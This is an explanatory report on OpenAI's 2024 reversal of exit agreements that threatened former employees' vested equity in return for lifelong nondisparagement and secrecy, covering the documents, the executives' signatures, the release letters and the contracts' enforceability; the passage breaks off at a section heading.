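# OpenAI's 2024 reversal on exit agreements and its release of former employees

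## What OpenAI's exit agreements required before May 2024

Until May 2024, OpenAI, the San Francisco company that makes ChatGPT, asked departing employees to sign a contract promising never to disparage the company or reveal the contract's terms. Anyone who refused risked losing equity they had already earned. Kelsey Piper (2024) made the arrangement public on 17 May 2024 in the Vox article *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can’t*. Within a week, OpenAI had apologised and begun to undo it. How much it undid depends on the full contents of the exit papers, which went well beyond the threat to equity that made the news.

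### Equity that is earned but hard to sell

Start-ups often pay staff partly in equity, a share in the company. Employees accept a lower starting salary for the chance of a large gain years later, according to Business Insider. Piper wrote in her second story for Vox, on 22 May 2024, that equity often made up most of what OpenAI employees expected to earn.

Employees earn the equity in stages by staying at the company. OpenAI's *Amended and Restated Limited Liability Company Agreement of Aestas, LLC* (2023), the founding document of a holding company for the equity, set a four-year schedule. Employees earned nothing in the first year, a quarter of the grant on the first anniversary, and the rest in equal monthly instalments. Someone who left after exactly two years had earned half, and that half is called vested equity. The other half lapsed on departure, which is normal and drew no complaints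 in this case. Employees in the technology industry tend to regard vested equity much as they regard salary already in the bank. A company's taking back or cancelling vested equity is called clawback.

OpenAI employees held their equity as profit participation units ("units") rather than ordinary stock. Units are a claim on future profits, and OpenAI warned on the first page of the Aestas agreement that there might never be any.

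Units were also hard to sell. OpenAI was a private company, so its units did not trade on a stock exchange, and a holder who wanted to sell generally had to wait for a tender offer, a sale organised by the company in which holders may sell to chosen buyers. Fortune (2024) reported that in a later tender offer, in December 2024, the Japanese investor SoftBank offered to buy up to $1.6 billion of OpenAI stock, and each eligible holder could sell up to $10 million of it. Under the 2023 agreement, the holding company's manager, itself an OpenAI entity, decided when a tender offer took place, at what price, how many units holders could sell and which holders could take part.

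### What the equity documents required of a leaver

The controversial condition was in these equity documents, which employees accepted long before they thought of leaving. Section 7.5(c) of the Aestas agreement gave a departing holder 60 days to sign and deliver "a general release of claims" against the company and its other members. Otherwise, the holder's units were reduced to zero as of the day of departure, and the holder had to return any distributions received since then.

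A general release is ordinarily a waiver of the right to sue over things that have already happened. Section 7.5(c) fit that meaning. It covered matters "up to and including" the time of departure and protected some of the leaver's rights, such as claims over anything the company did afterwards. It did not mention criticism or secrecy. A careful employee who read it on joining could reasonably have expected to sign a waiver and nothing more. But the section also required a release "in form and substance acceptable to the Company". OpenAI would therefore decide whether the document was good enough, so a leaver could not safely meet the condition by having a lawyer draft a plain waiver.

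The same agreement gave OpenAI two further powers that applied whether or not the leaver signed. OpenAI could cancel units, at its sole discretion, when it removed a holder on certain grounds, including a good-faith finding that the person's continued membership would be "materially adverse to the interests of the Company". Piper summarised this as a power to wipe out the equity of any employee the company terminated. The text is narrower, though "materially adverse" leaves much to OpenAI's judgement.

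OpenAI's other power was fair-market-value redemption. The agreement called a person who left a "Withdrawn Member", who kept an economic interest but had no vote or say. OpenAI could buy out that interest for cash at any time, at a value set under its own documents, even if the holder didn't want to sell.

### What the release contained

In a 2024 exit letter, which Vox later published, OpenAI (2024) reminded people who had resigned that they had to sign a release within 60 days "in order to retain such Units", and said it would provide the document. The release was a contract of 25 numbered paragraphs.

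The agreement contained the expected waiver of claims, which was very broad. The employee gave up claims for discrimination, unpaid wages, fraud, retaliation and whistleblowing, as far as the law allowed, including claims they did not yet know about. The rest of the contract added new duties.

Paragraph 14 contains the nondisparagement clause, a promise not to make damaging statements about the company. The employee agrees not to make "disparaging, defamatory, libelous, or derogatory statements" to any third party in a manner "reasonably calculated to harm OpenAI's reputation". The clause has no exception for statements that are true or based on public information. It also has no end date, which is why Piper described it as a ban for the rest of the employee's life. The phrase about manner leaves some room for argument, and one former employee who signed later wrote that they had assumed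 the clause could not possibly cover reasonable, factual criticism. OpenAI made no matching promise about the employee, as it would have under a mutual nondisparagement clause, which binds both sides. This difference became important once OpenAI started releasing former employees from their obligations.

The same paragraph bars the employee from interfering with OpenAI's relationships with current or prospective employees, suppliers and investors, among others. That is broad enough to work as a non-solicitation clause, a promise not to recruit the company's staff or take its business relationships. Elsewhere, the contract lists "non-solicitation" among the employee's duties. It also lists "non-competition", although no numbered paragraph sets out such a duty.

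Every OpenAI employee had already agreed on joining to keep inside information confidential, and the release left that obligation in force. Paragraph 10 also required the employee to keep the terms of the release itself confidential "now and forever" from everyone except a lawyer, a tax adviser, an accountant and immediate family. The employee would be liable if any of those people disclosed them. In Piper's reading, even acknowledging that the agreement existed was a breach.

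The contract still allowed an employee to file a charge with a government agency, give it information or take part in its investigations, but the employee gave up any money that might result. The secrecy and nondisparagement terms did not override court orders or rights under federal labour law that no contract can remove, and the employee could still disclose information about sexual harassment. These exceptions did not protect a researcher who wanted to tell a newspaper that the company was careless about safety.

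Paragraph 11 made an employee who breached the agreement liable for "all damages OpenAI might incur". The company could also seek an injunction, recover its legal fees and take back the equity. A person who signed and kept their equity could therefore still lose it for criticising OpenAI five years later. Disputes went to private arbitration in San Francisco, and only a document signed by both sides could change the terms.

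OpenAI gave departing employees nothing new in return for these promises. An employer that wants a departing employee's silence usually pays extra severance as consideration, the legal term for what each side gives in exchange for the other's promise. The only consideration named in paragraph 1 of the release is that the employee keeps the units that have already vested.

In *OpenAI #8*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz retold the account of Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI fired. Aschenbrenner said the company dismissed him just before his first equity was due to vest, then offered him that equity, worth close to a million dollars, if he signed the exit papers. He refused. He did not yet own that equity, whereas most departing employees were asked to sign to keep equity they already owned.

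### Seven days to sign

The equity documents gave departing employees 60 days to sign the release, but under paragraph 24 the release became void if they didn't sign it within seven. Vox found the seven-day deadline in two cases, and found that OpenAI resisted requests for more time. When one employee asked for another week to review the papers, a company representative answered that the release "requires your signature within 7 days". A second employee asked for two more weeks, and a representative replied that "if you don't sign, it could impact your equity", adding that this was true for everyone and that the company was "just doing things by the book".

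The release includes an acknowledgement that the employee "has been advised to consult with legal counsel". A week is little time to find an employment lawyer, especially one who understands a two-tier holding company. Mowshowitz, who went through the emails that Vox published, concluded that OpenAI gave people more time when they pressed for it. This made the deadline somewhat less strict, but only for those who guessed that it could be extended.

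Piper asked four experts in employment and labour law whether such terms were normal. One of them, the California attorney Chambord Benton-Hayes, said it was "egregious and unusual" for a company to threaten to claw back vested equity.

A specialist who writes employment agreements of this kind took a more lenient view. Before reading the Vox reporting, the specialist contacted Mowshowitz to argue that OpenAI's conduct was mostly standard. The specialist thought that anyone who receives equity should expect a nondisparagement clause, and that anyone who signs without a lawyer has only themselves to blame. But the specialist also thought it unfair to stretch a "release of claims" into a permanent and secret ban on criticism, and considered the seven days highly unusual and unacceptable. Around 21 days would have been more typical.

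The two opinions conflict less than they seem to. Benton-Hayes was judging the threat to property that employees already owned, while the specialist was mainly defending nondisparagement as a condition of receiving equity, which is fairly common when employees know about it from the start. Neither defended OpenAI's practice of presenting the condition when employees left. At least one person who signed later received legal advice that a court probably would not enforce the agreement.

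### How the terms came out

Most people signed, and then could not explain why they were silent. Daniel Kokotajlo, a governance researcher who had joined OpenAI in 2022, did not sign. He resigned in April 2024 after losing confidence that the company would behave responsibly as it approached artificial general intelligence, its term for AI systems "generally smarter than humans". In a 4 June statement, which thezvi reproduced in full, he wrote that the paperwork and his exchanges with the company had made it clear he would lose his vested equity in 60 days if he refused. He and his wife decided that his freedom to speak was worth more than the equity. He told OpenAI that he thought the policy was unethical, and the company accepted his decision.

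Kokotajlo put the sum at roughly $1.7 million, the vast majority of his net worth, in an interview with Kevin Roose of The New York Times that the NZ Herald republished. TIME later reported about $2 million. Kokotajlo was still bound by the confidentiality obligation he had accepted on joining, so he could not publish the company's secrets. But he had never agreed to keep quiet about the release, and he said publicly how much refusing it had cost him.

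Piper's story appeared on 17 May, the same week that Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who led its long-term safety team with him, resigned. Leike's first public explanation was "I resigned", and people outside the company were wondering why no former employees would talk. Piper had seen the exit agreement and offered it as the reason. After publication, an OpenAI spokesperson told her that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources close to the company understood this as a change of policy. When she asked whether it was one, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

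In her first story, she wrote as if Kokotajlo had lost his money, but he kept it, as he had confirmed by late May. He left in April, so his 60 days could not have run out before May 31, and by then OpenAI had publicly promised not to cancel anything. His case therefore shows that the company made the threat, but not whether it would have carried it out.

The second story, on 22 May, was based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Vox published the important ones, including the exit letter, the release and parts of the Aestas agreement. Senior executives had signed several of the documents, which led to a separate dispute. Piper also reported that when one departing employee refused to sign and hired a lawyer, OpenAI stopped threatening to cancel his units and instead told him he would be excluded from future tender offers.

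The company had that second threat available because its powers did not all come from the same place. Those over the units came mainly from the equity documents, which bound every holder. Those over speech came from the release, which bound only the people who had signed it. Separately, OpenAI could:

- cancel vested units, if the holder delivered no acceptable release within 60 days, if it removed the holder on certain grounds, or if the holder broke the release;
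- bar the sale of units, by leaving the holder out of a tender offer;
- redeem a former employee's units at fair market value, at any time and without consent;
- bring a claim over criticism, for damages, an injunction and legal costs;
- keep the agreement secret, by holding signers to their promise not to reveal its terms.

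## Altman's apology of 18 May and the dispute over what executives knew

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, responded to Piper's first story in a post on X the next day, 18 May 2024. By then the story had caused what Vox called a "firestorm" inside the company.

Altman wrote that OpenAI had "never clawed back anyone's vested equity", and would not do so if people refused to sign a separation agreement or a nondisparagement clause. He acknowledged that the company's earlier exit papers had a provision about "potential equity cancellation", but wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". He called it one of the few times he had been "genuinely embarrassed" running OpenAI. Lokmat Times carried the last part of the post, in which he said that his team had already been fixing the standard paperwork for about a month, and that any former employee worried about an old agreement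 could contact him, "and we'll fix that too".

### What the post offered former employees

The promise not to punish people for refusing to sign mattered most to employees who had not yet left, and to the very few who, like Kokotajlo, had already refused. Most former employees had signed, and Altman did not release them from their agreement not to criticise the company. He mentioned nondisparagement only once, in brackets, as something people could decline without losing equity. He apologised for the threat to equity but not for the ban on criticism.

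Former employees who had signed an agreement had to write to Altman individually to ask him to fix it, and he didn't explain what that would involve. They had promised never to disparage the company he ran, and OpenAI still decided whether and when they could sell their units. Piper reported that critics thought Altman's post did too little for former employees. Four days later, OpenAI said it would contact them itself.

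The post also left some doubt about whether people who had signed the release could keep their equity if they later spoke out. The release let OpenAI take back their equity for breach of contract, and Altman's specific promise covered only people who had not signed. His statement that "vested equity is vested equity, full stop" was broad enough to cover everyone, but the release could be changed only by a document signed by both sides, so relying on a post on X would have been risky.

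Altman said the problem was in the "exit docs", which was also incomplete. The holding company's Aestas agreement contained the condition too, and rewriting the exit papers would not remove it from there.

### Why the threat worked without being carried out

Altman's claim that OpenAI had never clawed back vested equity may well be true. Kokotajlo, the one person who seemed at first to have lost his units, kept them. But the threat of losing equity could get people to sign without OpenAI ever carrying it out. Fortune (2024) quoted a former employee who had signed both the nondisparagement promise and the promise to keep it secret "for no other reason than to avoid" losing equity, so OpenAI had no reason to cancel that person's units.

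The threat could work even if employees doubted that OpenAI would carry it out. Suppose an employee held $1 million of vested units and saw a one-in-ten chance that OpenAI would cancel them. Refusing to sign would have an expected cost of $100,000 and gain the employee only the freedom to criticise a former employer, so most people would sign. The secrecy clause made the risk harder to judge, because leavers could not easily ask earlier leavers what had happened to them. Even if OpenAI had never cancelled anyone's equity, that would have reassured only people who knew about it.

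OpenAI could also make units nearly worthless without cancelling them, by excluding the holder from tender offers. It had warned the employee who hired a lawyer that it would do this. The loss would have been serious, since employees had recently been able to sell their stakes in a deal that valued the company at $86 billion.

Vox asked OpenAI whether it had used this tactic or planned to. A spokesperson replied that former employees had historically been able to sell at the same price "regardless of where they work". This addressed people who had joined a competitor but did not answer the question about those who had refused to sign. Vox could not establish who had authorised the warning.

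### The signatures

The strongest evidence against Altman's claim of ignorance came on 22 May, when Piper's second story identified the executives who had signed the papers.

| Paper | What it required | Signed by | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aestas agreement | An acceptable release within 60 days, or the units fall to zero | Sam Altman, chief executive | 10 April 2023 |
| Exit letter | A signed release within 60 days to keep vested units | Jason Kwon, chief strategy officer, and Diane Yoon, vice president of people | 2024 |
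| General release | Lifelong nondisparagement and secrecy, in return for keeping vested units | Brad Lightcap, chief operating officer | As late as 29 April 2024 |

Piper wrote that she had checked the signature page of the holding company's agreement to find out who had set up the arrangement. It had three signatures, all Altman's. Mowshowitz later pointed out that one of the releases Lightcap had signed was dated 29 April 2024, less than three weeks before the apology.

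The damage these signatures do to Altman's account depends partly on what he meant by "this". He had signed an agreement containing the provision 13 months earlier, which is evidence against him if he meant that he did not know it existed. The agreement is weaker evidence if he meant that he did not know staff were using the provision to press people into silence. Section 7.5(c) did not mention criticism, and nothing in the Aestas agreement would have shown him what the human resources department was writing to people who asked for more time.

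Kwon, Yoon and Lightcap are harder to defend on the same grounds, because anyone who even skimmed the exit letter or the release would have learned about the threat.

Vox asked OpenAI how the clauses could have got into the holding company's papers without Altman's knowledge. The company did not answer directly, and Kwon instead sent a statement apologising for "the distress this has caused great people who have worked hard for us" and promising that OpenAI would do better. OpenAI did not respond when Vox asked whether Altman's public statements contradicted the papers he had signed.

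Also on 22 May, Altman, Kwon and Lightcap took questions about the agreements at the company's weekly staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). All three had signed documents that Vox published. Bloomberg relied on one unnamed person and did not report what the executives answered. The meeting also briefly covered a dispute over a ChatGPT voice that the actress Scarlett Johansson considered too similar to her own.

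### When OpenAI noticed the problem

In a message to staff that was leaked to Vox, Kwon wrote that the provision had been in place since 2019 and that "The team did catch this ~month ago". He took the blame for how long it had lasted. About a month before the week of the apology would put the discovery in mid to late April, which fits Altman's statement that his team had been fixing the paperwork for about a month.

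The February date comes from Mowshowitz, who wrote that OpenAI claimed to have noticed the problem in February and begun updating its papers in April. This would fit Altman's post, since he described only when the fixing started, but not Kwon's message, because to "catch" a problem is to notice it. Kwon's own words are better evidence than a second-hand summary of the company's position. But he had a reason to prefer the later date, since it shortens the time during which OpenAI knew about the threat and kept making it.

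The release of 29 April is awkward for the company on either account because it still used the old language. If the team noticed the problem in mid or late April, the lag was a week or so and could be ordinary administrative delay. If it noticed in February, the lag was at least two months. Mowshowitz argued that two months was more than enough time to stop pressing people to sign, even if the new papers were not ready. Stopping would have taken one instruction to the staff who handled departures. OpenAI did not publicly acknowledge the problem until Piper reported it.

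Accounts also differ on when the practice began. The forum post *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* dates the lifelong ban on criticism to 2017 at the latest, two years before Kwon's date. The two dates probably refer to different things. OpenAI had no equity units it could threaten to take away until it created its for-profit arm in 2019. The company seems to have asked departing employees for silence first and tied that silence to equity later.

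### Could Altman have missed it?

Altman may well have signed the Aestas agreement without reading section 7.5(c). Chief executives sign many long documents on their lawyers' advice. If Kwon was right about 2019, the provision was about four years old when Altman signed, and the lawyers may have carried it over from an earlier version. One officer often signs the same page several times on behalf of related companies, so the three signatures are less damning than they look.

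Some of Altman's defenders argued instead that a manager as shrewd as he was would never have chosen this scheme, because OpenAI gave the papers to everyone who left and it was bound to come out. But it stayed out of the news for about five years. Signers had promised to keep it secret, and it became public only after Kokotajlo had refused to sign. In 2023, a manager could reasonably have thought, given that record, that it would stay secret. Even if Altman would not have designed the scheme, he could have learned of it later and left it in place.

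There are two better reasons to doubt him. The clause was unusual and aggressive, and lawyers generally tell a client when they put such a term in a contract. Mowshowitz thought lawyers would not add a term like this without asking. Also, nearly every departing employee was accepting such a ban for no extra pay, and an executive who knew that would have had good reason to ask why.

Several journalists concluded that Altman knew. Gizmodo wrote that the leaked papers "suggest Altman did know", and Piper found it hard to understand how executives could have signed them without realising what was happening. These are inferences from the signatures, which make Altman responsible for the agreement but cannot establish what he read. He more or less conceded that responsibility when he wrote that he should have known. He could plausibly have overlooked one subsection in April 2023, but it is much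 harder to believe that he heard nothing about a standard company practice between 2019 and 2024. However, no published email or memo shows anyone telling him about it.

### Sworn statements

The most direct accusation came in April 2025, in a lawsuit that OpenAI co-founder Elon Musk had brought against Altman and the company for allegedly abandoning its nonprofit mission. Goldman (2025), in *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk’s lawsuit*, reported that twelve former employees, including Kokotajlo, had asked to submit a brief on the nonprofit question. One of them, the researcher Todor Markov, attached a three-page declaration, made under penalty of perjury. He called Altman "a person of low integrity who had directly lied to employees" about how much he knew of the nondisparagement agreements and how involved he was in them.

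According to Futurism, Markov based his belief that Altman had lied on an all-hands meeting at which Altman told staff he had not known about the clause. Vox published the signed papers immediately afterwards. The meeting may have been the one on 22 May, though Bloomberg's report doesn't confirm it. Markov is a good witness to what Altman told employees, but he seems to have relied on the same signatures as everyone else to conclude that Altman was lying. He also argued that Altman was probably lying about other things, including OpenAI's commitment to its charter, the company's published statement of its mission and principles. This opinion depends on his being right about the exit agreements.

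Markov was working for Anthropic, a competitor of OpenAI, but he told Goldman that a large part of his life's savings was in OpenAI equity and that he could lose a lot of money if Musk won. OpenAI did not comment directly on his allegations about Altman. The judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, later refused to accept the former employees' brief, saying that it contained factual assertions and did not help with the legal questions then before her. She did not rule on whether Markov's account was true.

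The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and much of the testimony concerned Altman's honesty. The Mendocino Voice (2026) reported that Rosie Campbell, a former safety employee who had joined Markov in the 2025 filing, described OpenAI's shift from research towards commercial products. Tasha McCauley, who had been on the board that fired Altman in November 2023, testified that its members had "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". The article does not report either witness discussing the exit agreements. McCauley had left the board six months before the agreements became public, so her testimony concerns Altman's general reliability rather than his 18 May post.

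Altman took the stand on 12 May 2026. Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo, asked him whether he had a history of being "deceptive" in business (Bloomberg Government, *Altman Testifies About ‘Hair-Raising’ OpenAI Chat With Musk*). Altman said under oath that he was an honest and trustworthy businessperson (Ortutay and O'Brien, 2026, *Sam Altman defends himself as a ‘honest and trustworthy businessperson’*). Such a general answer is weak evidence of what he knew about a particular clause in the exit agreements.

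The jury found for OpenAI and Altman in less than two hours, according to KTVU's *Live updates* (2026). Their lawyers had argued that Musk knew about the plans for a for-profit company, supported them, and sued too late. The jurors could accept that defence without deciding what Altman had known about the exit papers.

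## The May 2024 memo and letters to former employees

OpenAI began releasing former employees from the ban on criticism on 22 May 2024, the day Piper's second story appeared. A spokesperson first told Vox that the company was contacting people who had signed "a standard exit agreement" to tell them it would not cancel their vested equity and that their nondisparagement obligations were over. In a fuller statement that evening, OpenAI said it had never taken away vested equity and never would, even from people who had not signed. It said it was removing nondisparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from the ones they had already signed "unless the nondisparagement provision was mutual". The company said it was "incredibly sorry that we're only changing this language now".

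Piper called OpenAI's statement a huge step beyond Altman's apology, because the company had named specific changes and would contact people itself. She also wanted OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company, but the statement did not include that promise.

On 23 May, OpenAI wrote to former employees that it "has not canceled, and will not cancel, any vested units", "regardless of whether you executed the agreement", according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024). Unlike Altman's specific promise of 18 May, the message covered people who had signed, and Bloomberg reported that they would keep their vested equity even if they spoke out about the company. It also reported that OpenAI was releasing "a majority" of past employees, without saying who the others were.

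### Different letters for different people

The wording of OpenAI's letters varied. Several recipients compared theirs in the comments under *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI*, the forum post that dated the ban on criticism to 2017 or earlier.

| Recipient | OpenAI's wording | Terms covered |
|---|---|---|
| Some former employees | It "does not intend to enforce the Agreement" | The whole release, apparently including the promise to keep its terms secret |
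| Beth Barnes, head of research at METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities | It would release her from two provisions of the general release, and "does not intend to enforce" them in other papers she had signed | Nondisparagement and non-solicitation |
| A person employed in 2017 | It "is releasing you from any non-disparagement and non-solicitation provision" | Nondisparagement and non-solicitation |

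The narrower letter freed the 2017 employee to criticise OpenAI but did not lift the employee's promise never to acknowledge that the agreement existed. Saying "OpenAI released me" would have revealed the agreement. The employee wrote back to the human resources department for permission to talk about it and got it, but a more cautious person might have stayed silent.

That employee suspected the difference was due to the year they left. They had no equity in 2017, so their exit agreement contained no threat to take any. But Barnes had equity, and OpenAI still released her from only two provisions, so the year cannot be the whole explanation.

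### The exception for mutual agreements

The exception for mutual nondisparagement applied to former employees who had negotiated a promise from OpenAI in return for their own. It did not affect people who had signed the standard release, which bound only the employee. An ordinary reason to treat mutual agreements differently is that each side had promised not to disparage the other in exchange for the same promise, and OpenAI could not end its own obligation without the other person's agreement. OpenAI could still have released these former employees from their obligations, but it chose not to.

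Who held such agreements has to be inferred. Piper wrote in the comments that they included Sutskever and probably the leaders of Anthropic, several of whom had left OpenAI to found it. Jacob Hilton, a former OpenAI researcher, guessed that the exception covered only the original Anthropic group and perhaps a handful of other senior people. Neither cited a document. If they were right, the exception covered few people, but they included some of those who knew most about how OpenAI was run.

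### Could OpenAI go back on the letters?

Barnes pointed out that the release could be changed only in a document signed by both sides. She had received an email, and she and OpenAI had signed nothing new. Former employees had also given OpenAI nothing in exchange for its promise to release them, and a promise without consideration is normally not a contract.

Neither objection invalidates the release under California law, which governs it. Under section 1541 of the California Civil Code, a creditor can release someone from an obligation in writing, "with or without new consideration". OpenAI was giving up its own right, so it did not need anything in return. But the wording matters more when the creditor receives nothing. In *Release Agreement (CA)*, a drafting guide for lawyers, McGinity (2018) advises that a written release without new consideration must be express.

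The broadest letter had the weakest wording. It said that OpenAI "does not intend to enforce" the terms, which was a plan the company could change. The 2017 employee's letter said that OpenAI "is releasing you", by which it gave up the right immediately. That employee was therefore released from fewer terms, but probably more firmly. People who received the broader letter could also point to OpenAI's public statement of 22 May that it was "releasing" former employees.

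A former employee whose letter fell short of an express release could argue instead that OpenAI had waived its rights, meaning that it knowingly and deliberately gave them up. A waiver needs no payment. It may not need both parties' signatures either, because paragraph 19 of OpenAI's release requires them for an amendment but mentions waivers separately, without that requirement. However, a party can often withdraw a waiver of future duties after fair notice, unless the other side has already relied on it, and a lifelong promise of silence consists almost entirely of future duties. Paragraph 19 also provides that waiving one term does not waive any other unless OpenAI expressly says so. A letter that waived only the nondisparagement clause would therefore leave the secrecy clause in force, as the 2017 employee feared.

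Under promissory estoppel, a court can enforce a clear promise that someone made without getting anything in return if another person reasonably relied on it, the person who made it should have foreseen that, and breaking it would cause harm. A researcher who received the letter in May, published a critical essay in June, and lost their units in July would have a strong case, since OpenAI had told them plainly that it would not cancel vested units. A researcher who stayed silent would have a weaker case, because they would not yet have acted on the letter.

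After May 2024, OpenAI would have had great difficulty suing anyone over ordinary criticism, because it would have had to argue that its own public promise meant nothing. Even a former employee with a good defence would have had to pay half the cost of arbitration, although the loser generally paid the winner's lawyers. A short new agreement signed by both sides would have removed most of the doubt about whether such a suit could succeed.

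### Was the old release enforceable?

Flaws in the letters matter less if the ban on criticism was never valid. The first reason to doubt its validity is that, in contract law, a promise to let people keep what they already own normally does not count as consideration.

OpenAI could answer that the equity documents had made a general release a condition of keeping the units, so by accepting a release it gave up its power to cancel them, which was worth a great deal. This argument is fairly strong for the waiver of legal claims but much weaker for lifelong silence, which those documents did not mention. OpenAI could still rely on its right to reject a release it found unacceptable, but only if a judge or arbitrator accepted that this right let it add any duty it liked.

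Under paragraph 18, if a court strikes out one term, the others survive. A former employee could therefore defeat the ban on criticism and still be unable to sue over unpaid wages. If Aschenbrenner's account is right, he would have received real consideration had he signed, because his equity had not yet vested.

#### California's law on silencing employees

Section 12964.5 of the California Government Code also bars separation agreements from prohibiting a person from disclosing unlawful acts in the workplace. If a nondisparagement clause limits what the person can disclose about working conditions, the employer must state in the agreement that they may still discuss harassment, discrimination or anything else they have reason to believe is unlawful. A provision that breaks these rules is unenforceable.

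OpenAI's release lacked the sentence required by the California Government Code. Its narrower exceptions did not tell employees that they could speak about racial discrimination or fraud, for example. Read literally, the Code makes the whole nondisparagement clause unenforceable without that sentence, even against criticism unrelated to unlawful acts. A court might instead strike out only the part that stops people from reporting such acts. The law would then protect a former employee who reported fraud, but not one who criticized OpenAI for reckless but legal conduct.

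The same law requires an employer to tell the employee that they have a right to consult a lawyer and to give them at least five business days to do so. Seven calendar days normally contain exactly five business days, so OpenAI's seven-day deadline probably met the legal minimum unless a public holiday fell in that week.

California widened its protections through the Silenced No More Act, which took effect on 1 January 2022, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Department Releases Guidance Addressing Confidentiality and Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2022). People who left before then may not be able to use the wider protections.

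#### The McLaren Macomb decision

Federal labour law offered another argument. In *McLaren Macomb* (2023), the National Labor Relations Board, the agency that enforces employees' rights to organise and act together, ruled against severance agreements with broad nondisparagement and confidentiality terms. According to Foley & Lardner's *A New NLRB Roadmap for Reversing McLaren Macomb*, an employer breaks the law merely by offering such an agreement if it would require employees to give up those rights. On its face, OpenAI's release fits that description well.

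But the decision applies only to non-supervisory employees, including those without a union, according to Thompson Coburn (2026), so a former team leader at OpenAI might not be protected. It also covers only speech about pay, benefits and working conditions. It would clearly protect an engineer who complained that colleagues were working dangerous hours, but probably not one who warned that the company's next model could endanger the public, unless the warning was also about how OpenAI treated staff who raised such worries.

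OpenAI could also point out that the release preserved "protected concerted activity", the legal term for employees acting together over their working conditions. But this exception probably would not make the rest of the release lawful, because most people who read a sweeping ban on disparagement would not know which remarks the exception protected and would probably keep quiet.

The decision has also lost some of its official backing since 2024. In February 2025, the board's acting general counsel, its chief prosecutor, withdrew the guidance on enforcing it, including the part that applied it to agreements people had already signed. The ruling remained in force, as Perkins Coie (2026) points out. The board applied it again in a case against Prime Communications on 7 April 2026, though two of the three members said they would be open to reconsidering it (NLRB (2026)). On 26 August, after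 the Senate had confirmed a third Republican member, General Counsel Crystal Carey asked the board to overrule it, according to Benesch. The new majority first overturned a different precedent, on discipline for workers' outbursts, as Law360's *NLRB Nixes Precedent Shift On Worker Outbursts* reported.

Given these arguments, OpenAI probably could not have enforced the ban on criticism as written, particularly against someone who left after 2021. This matches the legal advice Barnes received. But an employee with a week to decide could not have been sure of this. Hilton thought suing would have looked so bad for OpenAI that the clause's effect depended mainly on how bound people felt by it. He wrote that some may have felt silenced, while others may not have noticed the clause when they signed.

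### How many people did OpenAI release?

Aysja, a user of the forum LessWrong, published *Non-Disparagement Canaries for OpenAI* on 30 May, a week after the letters went out. The post estimated that more than 500 people might have signed the agreements, of whom only five had publicly reported being released. Aysja and unnamed collaborators thought OpenAI had probably not written to everyone.

They had started with an incomplete list of former staff, drawn partly from a public database called AI Watch. They then invited anyone not under such an agreement to leave a comment or send an email, and recorded the answers in a spreadsheet. The idea came from the "warrant canary", a company's notice that it has never received a secret government demand for customer data. If the notice disappears, readers can guess that a demand has arrived. Similarly, each report from someone not under an agreement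 was meant to make the silence of the others more noticeable.

The 500 were people who might have signed the agreement, and some had not. Aysja later removed three people from a list of former employees in safety and policy jobs because they said they had never signed it. Piper reported that one of them, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Safety Institute, had not received the agreement, which she took as a sign that OpenAI had not always required it.

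The five confirmations are even harder to interpret, because released people had many reasons to say nothing. Some, like the 2017 employee, may have thought they were still forbidden to mention the agreement. Hilton, whom OpenAI had released, said that some were still deciding what to say, most did not want to join a public controversy, and most had no wish to disparage their old employer anyway. He also thought some worried about remaining legal doubts and other ways OpenAI could retaliate.

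One former employee's silence is only weak evidence that they are still bound. If a reader thinks there is a 10% chance that a particular person is still bound, and one in fifty released people would publicly announce their release, that person's silence raises the chance only to about 10.2%.

Aysja had a better argument about people whose jobs required independence. The list included the head of safety at the US AI Safety Institute and the chief technology officer of its British counterpart. People in such posts had a strong reason to say publicly that they were free to criticise OpenAI. If half of them would have done so once released, one person's silence would raise the probability that OpenAI had left that person out from the same 10% to about 18%. That would be a reason to ask them, but it is far from proof.

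Piper replied in the comments that she was "quite confident" OpenAI had withdrawn the agreement widely. She knew of nobody who had signed after 2019 and not received the email, apart from people with mutual terms. People who had signed before 2019 did not reliably get the email, but in every case she knew of, OpenAI released them when they wrote to its HR department.

Piper had better evidence than a count of public comments. About half a dozen former employees had spoken to her before the letters went out, and all of them later told her that OpenAI had released them. Many others had since confirmed that they were released too. She had given out a number for Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and nobody had contacted her to say they had been left out. People who talk to a reporter are not a random sample, but a company that wanted to keep its critics quiet would be tempted to leave out people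 like them. Piper also doubted that OpenAI would break such a public promise, because doing so would be hard to hide and would gain the company little.

Aysja found this helpful but remained uneasy about the people in policy and safety testing. Piper guessed that OpenAI had released everyone on the list who had ever signed. Her account is more convincing for people who signed after 2019 without mutual terms. Those who left earlier fared worse, because they had to know they could ask.

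### The dispute over "interference"

Hilton also disputed the post's claim that the agreement barred former employees from doing anything that might damage OpenAI's finances. Aysja had based this on their promise not to "interfere" with the company's relationships with staff, suppliers and investors. Hilton thought the promise was meant only to stop people from taking those relationships for themselves, for example by luring away a supplier. Aysja replied that "interference" in contracts usually means anything that disrupts a business. On 1 June, aysja added a note to the post setting out Hilton's view and conceding that he might be right.

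On aysja's reading, a safety tester who published a damaging but fair result about an OpenAI model could be in breach if it put off an investor. The tester would not breach this sentence on Hilton's reading, but might still breach the ban on disparagement.

The wording of the release favours Hilton's reading, because the sentence about interference is the only one that fits the "non-solicitation" duty listed in paragraph 11. If Hilton is right, the release from "non-solicitation" in OpenAI's narrower, two-clause letters also covered the promise not to interfere. If aysja is right, Barnes and others who received those letters could still be under a broad duty that OpenAI never mentioned.

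## Later changes to share sales and reporting to regulators

OpenAI's letters of May 2024 assured former employees that they would keep their vested units but did not promise that they could sell them. The company could therefore still punish critics by preventing them from selling. It also left in force the confidentiality obligation that every employee had accepted on joining, so former employees still could not tell the public what they had seen at work. It was unclear how freely they could talk to the government.

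### Why the right to sell mattered

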